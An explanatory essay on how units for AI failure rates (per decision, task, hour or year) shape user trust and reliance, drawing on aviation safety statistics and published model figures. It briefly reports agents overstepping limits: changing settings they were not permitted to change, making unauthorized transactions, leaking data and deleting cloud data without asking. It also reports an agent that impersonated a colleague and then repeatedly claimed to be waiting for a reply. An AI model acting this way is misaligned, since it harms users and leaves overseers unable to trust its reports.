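# Units for reporting AI reliability to users and their effect on trust

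## What a failure rate counts and how units convert

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails divided by some amount of use. Safety engineers have used such rates for decades, and AI developers now publish them for both assistants, which give answers that a person then acts on, and agents, which take many actions themselves. The amount of use is measured in a unit, which can be a decision, a task, an hour of running, a mile, or a year of one person's use. Switching units changes the number even though the system is the same. People use that number to decide how much work to hand over and how closely to check it, so a good unit would help them rely on a system about as much as its reliability warrants.

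An imaginary office agent files expenses, books rooms and tidies shared folders. It fails 1 task in 500. Each task takes 6 minutes and involves 20 decisions, which are single steps that can be right or wrong. One person gives it 5 tasks a day, 250 days a year, so each year it handles 1,250 tasks, makes 25,000 decisions and runs for 125 hours.

| Unit | The agent's failures |
|---|---|
| Decision | about 1 in 10,000 |
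| Task | 1 in 500 |
| Hour of running | 1 in 50 |
| Working day | 1 in 100 |
| Year of one person's use | 2.5 on average, with a 92% chance of at least one |
| Ten years of one person's use | 25 on average |

Both rows are accurate, but someone selling this agent would quote the top one, and someone who wanted it out of the office would quote the bottom one.

### The arithmetic

If p is the chance of failure in one unit of use and n is the number of units, the expected number of failures is np. The agent gets through all n units without failing with probability (1 − p)^n, so the cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a year of tasks, np is 1,250 × 0.002 = 2.5, and the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.998^1250, or 0.918. The expected count is the same in hours (125 × 0.02) and in decisions (25,000 × 0.0001), provided n and p are in the same unit.

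The two formulas answer different questions, and they part company as use piles up.

| Stretch of use | Tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 days | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 days | 500 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 year | 1,250 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 years | 12,500 | 25 | practically 100% |

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly equal over a day, because two failures on the same day almost never happen, but they are far apart over a year. About 8% of users would see no failure in a year, 21% would see exactly one, and 11% would see five or more. The average of 2.5 includes repeat failures, whereas the 92% is the share of users with at least one failure, whether they had one or six. The chance of at least one failure also stops being informative over long periods. Over ten years it would be practically 100% both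 for this agent and for one ten times worse, while their expected counts would be 25 and 250.

As the row for 500 tasks shows, 37% of users would complete 500 tasks without a failure, so a rate of 1 in 500 does not guarantee a failure by the five-hundredth task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a study of how many steps language models can carry out without a mistake, rearranges the formula to find how long a job can be before the chance of completing it without a mistake drops below some level s. That length is ln(s)/ln(a), where a is the accuracy of one step. With s at one half, the length for the office agent is about 347 tasks, or 35 hours. Half of all users would therefore meet their first failure within 35 hours of running, even though failures come on average 50 hours apart.

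Converting between decisions and tasks uses the same formula, with n set to 20. If every decision has the same chance d of being wrong, and any wrong decision ruins the task, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − d)^20. Converting from tasks back to decisions requires a root. For an agent that fails 0.2% of its tasks, d = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^(1/20), or about 1 in 9,990. Dividing the task failure rate by 20 gives 1 in 10,000, which is accurate enough for an agent this good. Division is less accurate for a poor agent. If an agent failed half its tasks, it would be making errors on 3.4% of its decisions, but division gives 2.5%.

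Small risks per decision add up fast. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run with no wrong step falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of a clean run is never more than e^(−np), where np is the expected number of errors. For the office agent over a year, this bound is 8.21% and the exact chance is 8.19%, so the expected count is usually enough to estimate the chance of a clean run.

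These conversions assume that every step carries the same risk, that steps are independent, and that one wrong decision makes the whole task fail. Real agents break all of these conditions to some degree. The expected number of failures stays correct even when failures are linked, because averages still add up, but the 92% does not. The discussion of the case for failures per hour or per mile covers how far off it can be. The third assumption directly affects the conversion from a task rate back to a decision rate. Suppose the office agent notices and repairs half its wrong decisions before they cause harm. Its 1 failed task in 500 then corresponds to 1 wrong decision in 5,000. If it repairs nine in ten, the figure is 1 in 1,000. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues treat the simple formula only as a baseline. Users can't tell from a task rate alone whether an agent rarely errs or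 errs often and repairs its mistakes, but they would find the two agents very different to watch.

### What goes above and below the line

Much of the disagreement between published failure rates comes from differences in what the numerator counts. In 2025 OpenAI charted factual errors in ordinary ChatGPT traffic for its GPT-5 models and two older ones. For each model, it reported both the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses containing at least one major incorrect claim.

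| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Per claim, o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o, but per response its rate is higher. The textbook conversion formula also fails to predict the per-response rate from the per-claim rate. At roughly nine claims per response, o3's error rate of 12.7% per claim should leave about 70% of its responses with at least one error, about three times the 22.0% in the chart. Part of the gap must arise because the per-response rate counts only major errors. Wrong claims probably also cluster in the same responses.

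An "I don't know" is harder to classify than a small mistake. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If a failure is anything other than a right answer, the models' failure rates are nearly the same, at 76% and 78%. If only wrong answers count as failures, the rates are 75% and 26%. If declined questions are also removed from the denominator, they are 76% and 54%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a system behaves reliably, and should get credit for it, when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and abstains or passes the case to a person. That seems right for a medical question, but less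 obviously right for an agent that hands back half its expense claims, because the user wanted them filed.

Deciding what counts as a failure is even harder with agents. Wang and colleagues distinguish between a fault, which is a possible cause, an error, which is a state that has gone wrong, and a failure, which is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent. This is one failure out of one if we count tasks, but if we count decisions it could be one (the renaming),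 two (the renaming and the misdirected message) or more than eighty, depending on whether each turn of pointless waiting is a new mistake. Even careful readers disagree about where a run went wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model read failed runs in full and mark where each first went wrong, and in 37 of 88 runs it chose an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive. The two sets of labels answer slightly different questions, but calculating a rate per decision requires answering one of them.

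The failure count also depends on the tester's rules about time and permission. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty computer systems, recorded 1,948 failures in 3,000 trials, or 65%. In 317 of those failures, the agent ran out of time or steps before fixing the system. A tester who classed these as unfinished rather than failed, but still divided by 3,000, would report 54%. In 448 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. A tester who cared only whether the system worked again might have counted these as successes.

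A plain count also leaves out severity. Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure of risk, which is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose the office agent fails 25 times in ten years. Twenty-four of the failures take the user ten minutes each to fix, and one deletes a folder that takes 40 hours to rebuild, so the user loses 44 hours in total. With a rival agent that failed twice as often but never deleted anything, the user would lose about 8 hours. The rival looks twice as bad in every unit in the first table, but it is a much better agent. Some developers grade severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) sorts misbehaviour by coding agents into levels from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

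A failure rate needs a denominator. Pan and colleagues note that people rarely record exposure, the amount of use a system gets, so reports of AI incidents are usually counts that nobody can turn into rates. Twenty incidents in a thousand tasks is a far worse record than twenty in a billion. Even a recorded denominator can mislead, because an agent can inflate it by taking more steps. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. If that happened to the office agent on every task and it still failed 1 task in 500, its failure rate per decision would fall to about 1 in 40,000. If the time stretched in proportion, its rate per hour would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. Both published rates would be four times better, but the user would get the same results more slowly.

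A failure rate also depends on which cases go into the denominator, a set that statisticians call the reference class and that people easily misread. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy, based on a sample meant to resemble ordinary use. Its figures for factual errors instead come from conversations that users had already flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations and warns readers not to take the results as error rates in production, where the true rates should be much lower. Both kinds of figure are useful for comparing models, but only the forecast is close to a rate that users could multiply by the number of turns they take.

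A percentage is hard to use without these details. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% on the afternoon of September 3, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and ordinary noise between test runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's system card did not even give the number of test items. That number would help settle whether noise is a plausible explanation. With 500 items, chance alone could easily move a 4.2% rate by nearly two points either way, and with 5,000 items by little more than half a point.

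### Trust and reliance

Making users trust a system more is a poor goal for a published reliability figure, even a sound one. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, while reliance is what the user does, such as accepting the output, checking it or ignoring it. The usual source for this distinction is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed decades of work on autopilots, factory controls and similar machines. It defined trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Trust, it said, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do the job by hand. More recent work on AI advice, such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), similarly separates a willingness to be vulnerable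 from the act of following advice.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. These definitions apply fairly well to AI, but the idea of a machine with one level of capability for trust to match applies less well. Lee and See already allowed for trust that varies by function, and trust in a general-purpose assistant needs to vary a great deal, because the assistant may be excellent at one request and poor at the next.

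Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than the alternative, which is usually the user's own judgment. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 54 of the 60 routine questions but only 8 of the 40 unusual ones. A user who follows the assistant on the routine questions and overrules it on the unusual ones is right 54 + 32 = 86 times. If reassuring information about the assistant then leads this user to follow it on all 100 questions, their score drops to 62. The same reassurance would help a sceptic who had been overruling the assistant every time, raising their score from 38 to 62.

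On these disagreements the assistant is right 62% of the time and the person 38%, so somebody who knew only those two figures should always follow the assistant, even though following it 60 times in 100 would be best. Restating the 62% per hour or per year would not help, because it would still not show when to overrule the assistant. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the chance that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They separate having the wrong level, like the reassured user who follows all 100 times, from having the right level but following at the wrong moments. Somebody who followed the assistant on 60 questions picked at random would be right on only about 52 of the 100. A stated failure rate could plausibly correct the level, but it is much harder to see how one overall rate could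 correct the timing.

Many researchers use a cruder definition, on which people rely appropriately if they accept correct output and reject incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, measures this with two rates, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In the example, the careful user scores 87% and 84%, and the reassured user scores 100% and 0%. The rates are useful, but the definition judges people with hindsight. If the careful user follows the assistant on a routine question and it makes one of its six errors there, the user has "over-relied", even though following it was the best available choice. Guo and colleagues make a related objection, that the definition mixes up mistaken beliefs about how good the AI is with poor choices about when to follow it.

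*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people go along with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns that people's ratings of trust do not show whether they rely on AI appropriately. If an experiment finds that a new way of stating reliability raises trust, that alone does not show that it helps anyone.

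For agents, reliance is mostly a matter of how much to check, which depends on both how likely failures are and how much harm they do. Suppose that checking one of the office agent's tasks takes 2 minutes and always catches a failure. Checking all 1,250 tasks would take about 42 hours a year and save only the 4.4 hours otherwise lost to failures. But if only 50 tasks a year involve deleting anything, checking those takes under 2 hours and saves 4. A sensible user would therefore check the tasks that involve deletion and leave the rest alone. To work that out, the user needs a failure rate per task, the number of tasks per year, and some idea of which failures waste the most time.

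People disagree about how much of this a published figure should convey. Some favour failures per task or per decision, the units in which people hand over work. Others favour failures per hour or per mile, as engineers do for machines that run for long stretches. A third group adds up the risk, either over a lifetime of use or across everyone who uses the system. A fourth group thinks no single unit is enough, and that users should see several figures or none.

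## The case for failures per task or per decision

People hand work to an AI system one job at a time. Someone about to ask an assistant about a drug dose, or let an agent file an expense claim, wants to know how likely that job is to go wrong. Supporters of per-use rates think a published figure should give that probability directly. A rate per task gives it for a whole job, and a rate per decision gives it for a single claim the user will act on. With a rate per hour or per year, the user would first have to work out what fraction of an hour or year the job represents.

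### Barnett's nine measures of air safety

Passengers also choose one flight at a time, and the people who measure air safety have long disagreed about units. In *Measure for Measure* (2007), Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, asked which measure is easiest to defend. He found nine in recent use. The table lists each one and its correlation with the measure he came to prefer, based on yearly US airline data from 1987 to 2006. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A hull loss is, roughly, an aircraft damaged beyond repair.

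| Measure | Correlation with death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Passenger death risk per randomly chosen flight | (the preferred measure) |
| Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger miles | 0.57 |
| Passenger deaths per million passengers carried | 0.56 |
| Hull losses per million departures | 0.56 |
| Yearly aviation deaths per million citizens | 0.53 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.41 |
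| Fatal accidents per flight hour | 0.35 |
| All accidents per flight hour | −0.13 |
| All accidents per million departures | −0.18 |

Barnett's method was to find the assumption behind each measure and check it against accident records. This produced four "general truths".

A flight's length makes almost no difference to a passenger's risk of death, and this matters most for the choice of unit. Fifteen scheduled US domestic jet flights had fatal accidents in those 20 years, and only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. Those fifteen flights averaged 626 miles, a little less than the 750-mile average for all domestic jet flights. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop. The distance and the time in the air are practically the same, so a rate per mile or per hour would make the two journeys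 look equally safe.

The other three truths concern what to count. A tally of fatal accidents counts a crash that kills all 300 people aboard the same as one that kills a single passenger out of 300. It therefore misses differences in safety, because pilots and cabin design affect how many people survive. Barnett describes two emergency landings, one in a dark field and one on a hillside after a midair collision over Connecticut, in which about 92% of the passengers survived accidents that could have killed everyone.

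Counting deaths has a different flaw, which is that the count depends on how full the plane was. A jet flying into a mountain with 120 people on board is not three times as strong a sign of danger as the same crash with 40. And 15 deaths among 15 passengers suggest a much worse problem than 15 among 250, where good emergency procedures may have saved the rest.

Finally, the total number of accidents is a poor guide to the risk of dying. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip with only minor injuries aboard. That landing counts as one accident, the same as a crash with no survivors. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

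Only death risk per randomly chosen flight, known as the Q-statistic, avoids all four problems. It is the chance that someone who picks a flight and a seat at random will be killed. To calculate Q, add up the share of passengers killed on each flight and divide by the number of flights. Suppose 10 million flights include one crash that kills everybody and another that kills one passenger in five. Q is then 1.2 divided by 10 million, or about 1 in 8.3 million. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) adds up deaths in a similar way, counting 65 accidents on US airlines as the loss of 13.9 full planeloads.

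Barnett also thinks the Q-statistic is easy to understand, because it gives passengers their odds of dying on a flight. Passengers killed per million carried is about as clear, but deaths per million flight hours is less so, because a reader would also need to know how many people landed safely during those hours.

Barnett's correlations suggest that the nine measures don't all move together, which is why the choice among them matters. But this evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. With only 20 yearly values, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and −0.18 is indistinguishable from zero. The table therefore can't establish that deaths per mile track the Q-statistic better than fatal accidents per hour do. It does suggest, as do the figures from the 1970s and 1980s, that the total number of accidents is nearly useless as a guide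 to death risk.

One response to this disagreement is to publish several measures and let readers form an overall impression, as the US National Transportation Safety Board did. Barnett objects that the measures rest on contradictory premises. If risk doesn't depend on distance, combining a rate per mile with a better measure makes the result worse. There is also no principled way to weight the measures, and attempts to build a "Dow Jones" index of air safety had failed. This objection is strong when every reader has the same question, such as a passenger's risk on the next flight, but weaker when readers have different questions. Barnett concedes, for example, that an aircraft insurer might care most about hull losses.

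### Flying against driving

Flying and driving are usually compared per mile. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing (1989) gave three reasons to distrust the most widely quoted figures, 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road, which make driving look 40 times as dangerous. First, the air figure was passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure was all deaths per vehicle mile. Second, the roads that compete with airlines are rural interstates, which differ from average roads. Third, the risk of driving varies widely with the driver, the car and the driving style.

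Barnett's finding about flight length adds a fourth reason. At 0.6 deaths per billion miles, an average 750-mile flight carries a risk of about 1 in 2.2 million. If shorter and longer flights carry the same risk, the fortyfold gap holds only for trips of average length. At the quoted road rate, driving would be 13 times as dangerous as flying over 250 miles and 80 times as dangerous over 1,500. For a driver with a tenth of the quoted risk, driving would be safer than flying on any trip shorter than about 190 miles.

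The unit also matters when comparing one kind of flight with another. Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero* gives US accident rates for 2011. Scheduled commuter flights had 2.3 times as many accidents per departure as the main airlines, but about eight times as many per flight hour. The rates imply that the average commuter flight lasted about 33 minutes and the average airline flight nearly two hours, so commuter planes made more take-offs and landings per flight hour. Barnett would object to counting accidents, since nobody died on either kind of flight that year, but the per-departure comparison is more useful to someone choosing between two flights.

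Flying has since become so safe that the choice of unit no longer affects which form of transport is safest. In 2026 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University published a comparison of US airline travel with other activities per mile, per trip or event, per hour, per year and per lifetime, and airlines were the safest form of transport on every measure. They had one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles, about a fiftieth of the air rate that Evans and colleagues examined. AvGeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective* gives the rate per use as one death per 97 million boardings. On that basis, a day's skiing is about 73 times as risky as boarding a flight, and running a marathon is about 200 times as risky.

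The university's researchers recommend the risk per event for a traveller worried about a single trip, and yearly or lifetime risks for public health comparisons. They also present the agreement between units as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the method. This doesn't conflict with Barnett's objection to blending the units into one impression, because they are checking whether a conclusion holds when the unit changes. For AI systems, this check is worth making whenever two products are close in reliability, because a change of unit can then reverse their order.

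### How far the argument carries over to AI

Barnett argues for counting flights because people choose flights, and because the danger depends on the number of flights rather than the miles flown. The first reason applies well to AI, since people choose which tasks to hand to an agent. The second is mostly false for AI, because a longer task usually gives an agent more chances to go wrong. A failure rate per task is therefore of little use unless the user also knows how big the tasks were.

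Counting hours doesn't solve this problem, because agents work at different speeds. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated working times alongside scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If we treat the scores as success rates, Astra fails 27% of its tasks and Sol 34%. Per hour, however, Astra fails about 0.41 times and Sol about 0.27 times. Astra looks 50% worse per hour because it gets through nearly twice as many tasks. A user with ten forms to fill in would finish sooner and with fewer failures using Astra, so the rate per task is the better guide to which model to choose.

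Barnett's numerator is harder to apply to AI. A developer could weight each failed task by the share of the work lost, so that an expense claim with one wrong line out of 20 counted as a twentieth of a failure. But the share of passengers killed in a crash cannot exceed 1, whereas an agent on a six-minute task can delete a folder that took 40 hours to build. Capping the weight at 1 would understate the failures users most need to hear about.

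### Errors per claim and per answer

For an AI assistant, each factual claim is a decision and each response is a task. A small error rate per claim can become a much larger error rate per response. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports both rates for three models, taken from an OpenAI system card, a developer's description of a model's safety tests. The tests used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

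| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but about 1 response in 17 had a major error. The conversion formula gives about that rate for responses with seven or eight independent claims each. Both columns put the three models in the same order, so a buyer choosing among them could use either. But the choice matters to a user deciding whether to check an answer, because 0.8% sounds negligible even when 1 response in 17 has a major error.

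The relation between the error rates per claim and per response can vary from one set of figures to another. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses had major errors. In the later figures, the rate per claim is about a quarter as high, but the rate per response is about 1.5 times as high. Different prompts, graders or definitions of an error could each explain this. Users can't safely work out one rate from the other, so a developer who has measured both should publish both.

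A model's error rate per claim can fall much more than its error rate per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than claims by GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% probably means that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%. Taken literally, it would require at least 19% of the older model's claims to have been wrong. Suppose the older model made 10 claims per response and got 5% of them wrong, so that 40% of its responses contained an error. A model with a 23% lower error rate per claim would lose nearly all of that advantage per response if it made between 12 and 13 claims instead of 10.

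Whether GPT-5.5 is much better or barely better therefore depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone who asks for ten restaurants and picks one relies on one claim, while a lawyer who forwards a whole memo to a client relies on every claim in it. The longer answers may also be more useful, which neither rate measures.

Developers could also improve either rate without making an assistant more reliable. If one of a response's ten claims is wrong, adding ten obvious truths halves the error rate per claim without correcting the mistake. An assistant that says very little will have a low error rate per response. One remedy is to adjust for length, as OpenAI does on HealthBench, a test of medical answers where longer responses have more chances to earn points. On the version for professionals, it deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A similar adjustment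 would make error rates per response easier to compare between models.

OpenAI continued to measure errors in both units through the summer of 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looks for mistakes, and the card reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model's card, repeats the tests and reports that Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller Luna model cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes a rate per response and a check on whether the model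 repeats the mistake a user had flagged, but no rate per claim.

Failures per task or per decision are the right units for somebody deciding whether to use an assistant now, but the figures don't yet give that person a probability. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that responses with an error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. That cut could take the rate from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%, and a sensible user would behave differently in the two cases. The prompts are also harder than everyday ones. Zvi says in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the GPT-5.5 model card, that conversations flagged for an older model's errors should give any new model a small edge, since the older model is certain to have done badly on them.

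Some published rates cover only a subset of questions that users can't identify in advance. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* discusses a figure of 86% for GPT-5.5 on a test called AA-Omniscience, which is the share of non-correct responses in which the model made something up instead of declining to answer. If a model answered 60% of questions correctly, an 86% rate would mean wrong answers to about 34% of all questions. The 86% shows how often the model fails to admit ignorance, but users don't know before asking whether their question is one the model can't answer.

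### Averages that describe no actual task

The main objection to a rate per task is that an average over many tasks may not describe any of them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A researcher who assumed 46% for every kind of task would greatly underestimate the agents' reliability at monitoring and overestimate it for serving code.

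This can lead to bad decisions about what to hand over. Suppose that a successful task saves three hours, and that briefing the agent and checking its work takes one hour whether or not it succeeds. At a 46% success rate, handing over a task saves an average of 23 minutes, so a researcher who knew only the overall rate would hand over everything. Using the separate success rates for each kind of task, handing over a monitoring task saves an average of about 82 minutes, while handing over a piece of serving code loses 15.

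An average success rate also changes with the mix of tasks. At OpenAI's rates, a team whose work was 80% monitoring and 20% serving code would see a success rate of 68%, and a team with the opposite mix would see 36%. The average can fall while an agent improves at every type of task. If the agent's success rates rose to 85% for monitoring and 35% for serving code, and the first team switched to the second team's mix in response, its overall rate would drop from 68% to 45%. This is a risk for agents because people tend to give them harder work as the agents get better.

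Supporters of per-task rates can reply that this is a reason to publish a separate rate for each kind of task, as Barnett did for kinds of flights. Barnett put the death risk for 2000 to 2006 at 1 in 70 million on domestic jet flights in the developed world, 1 in 2 million on flights within the developing world, and 1 in 1.5 million on flights between the two. A single worldwide figure would have been badly wrong for most passengers.

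Separate failure rates for different kinds of task are also the most direct way for published figures to help users judge when to rely on an assistant. In the earlier example, where a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, separate rates for routine and unusual questions would raise the user's score from 62 to 86 if the user could tell the two kinds apart.

Some developers already publish figures like these. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and recorded how often it did something harmful that nobody had asked for. Under the default policy on when to seek the user's approval, the rate was 3.0% overall, 4.3% for unauthorized transactions, 4.5% for data leaks, and 0.0% for destructive actions. Two of the category rates exceed the overall rate, so each category must have its own denominator. OpenAI made the tests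 deliberately hard, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary office work. The pattern may still help a user who can check only some of the agent's work, since it suggests checking payments before deletions.

Reliability depends on effort, meaning how much thinking the model does before it answers, as well as on the kind of task. Forlini quotes a disclaimer on the Astra launch post: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A user on a faster setting may therefore get a less reliable system than the headline scores suggest. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across levels of effort. In the August update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because most use happens there. A failure rate meant for ordinary users should also be measured at the settings they use most.

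Dividing tasks into kinds also has limits. A passenger can tell from the airports on a ticket which of Barnett's groups a flight belongs to, but a user often can't tell whether a question is routine, and the cases where an assistant fails may look exactly like the ones where it succeeds. Finer categories also leave fewer tests in each. If a developer spread 500 tests evenly over 20 kinds of task, each kind would get 25. An agent that truly failed 4% of the time on one kind would have a 36% chance of passing all 25 tests, and passing all 25 is compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%. The developer would need about 20 times as many tests to measure the rate for each kind as precisely as the overall rate.

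## The case for failures per hour or per mile

Some AI systems do continuous work that doesn't divide neatly into tasks. Two people could divide an agent's night of monitoring a company's servers into tasks in different ways, and a robotaxi adjusts its steering many times a second. Safety engineers met this problem long before AI, with autopilots, pumps and reactor controls. They count failures per unit of exposure, usually an hour of running or a mile travelled, because anyone can log hours and miles without deciding where one task ends and the next begins.

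A rate per hour also helps a user decide how long to leave a system alone. The office agent fails, on average, once every 50 hours it runs. If its user leaves it running for ten hours overnight, the chance of at least one failure by morning is 18%. To keep the chance of a failure between checks below 5%, the user would have to check on it about every two and a half hours.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

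The best-known target of this kind comes from aviation. Regulators in the US and Europe want each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft or kill most people aboard, to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the number in its guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all of an aircraft's systems together one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft can fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the allowance by 100 to get the target for each one.

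The hourly rate in this target is partly an accounting convention. Engineers work out the chance of a failure on a flight of average length, then divide by the length in hours. If flights average two hours, a target of one failure per billion hours allows a landing-gear fault that matters only at touchdown to happen once in 500 million landings. Aviation can therefore use an hourly target even though, as Barnett found, a passenger's risk of death hardly depends on the length of the flight.

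Engineers can't confirm a rate as low as one failure per billion flight hours by testing. To show it with 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that long. Engineers instead test individual parts, which fail much more often, and calculate how rarely a part and its backups would fail together.

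This method does not transfer well to AI. In Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the calculation doesn't directly apply to software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain in a finished program. Aviation regulators control software mainly by requiring rigorous development. AI agents are also software, and are much harder to inspect than an autopilot. A developer can still measure a failure rate of 1 in 50 hours, since 3,000 hours of running would produce about 60 failures, but could not demonstrate a rate of one in a billion hours.

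### Equipment that waits and equipment that runs

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic equipment that keeps machinery safe, measures failures both per use and per hour. For equipment needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, engineers estimate the probability of a dangerous failure per demand. For equipment in more frequent or constant use, they estimate dangerous failures per hour.

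| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

In each row the hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller than the figures per demand, and 10,000 hours is a little over a year.

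Read literally, the standard would put nearly every AI product in the hourly column, because people use assistants many times a day. The reasoning behind the two columns is more useful than the once-a-year threshold. An assistant's wrong answer can do harm only after somebody asks a question, so it makes sense to count its failures per question. An agent that moves money or changes settings all day can do harm at any moment, so it makes more sense to count its failures per hour. One product can fit both columns if its owner sometimes asks it questions and sometimes leaves it running.

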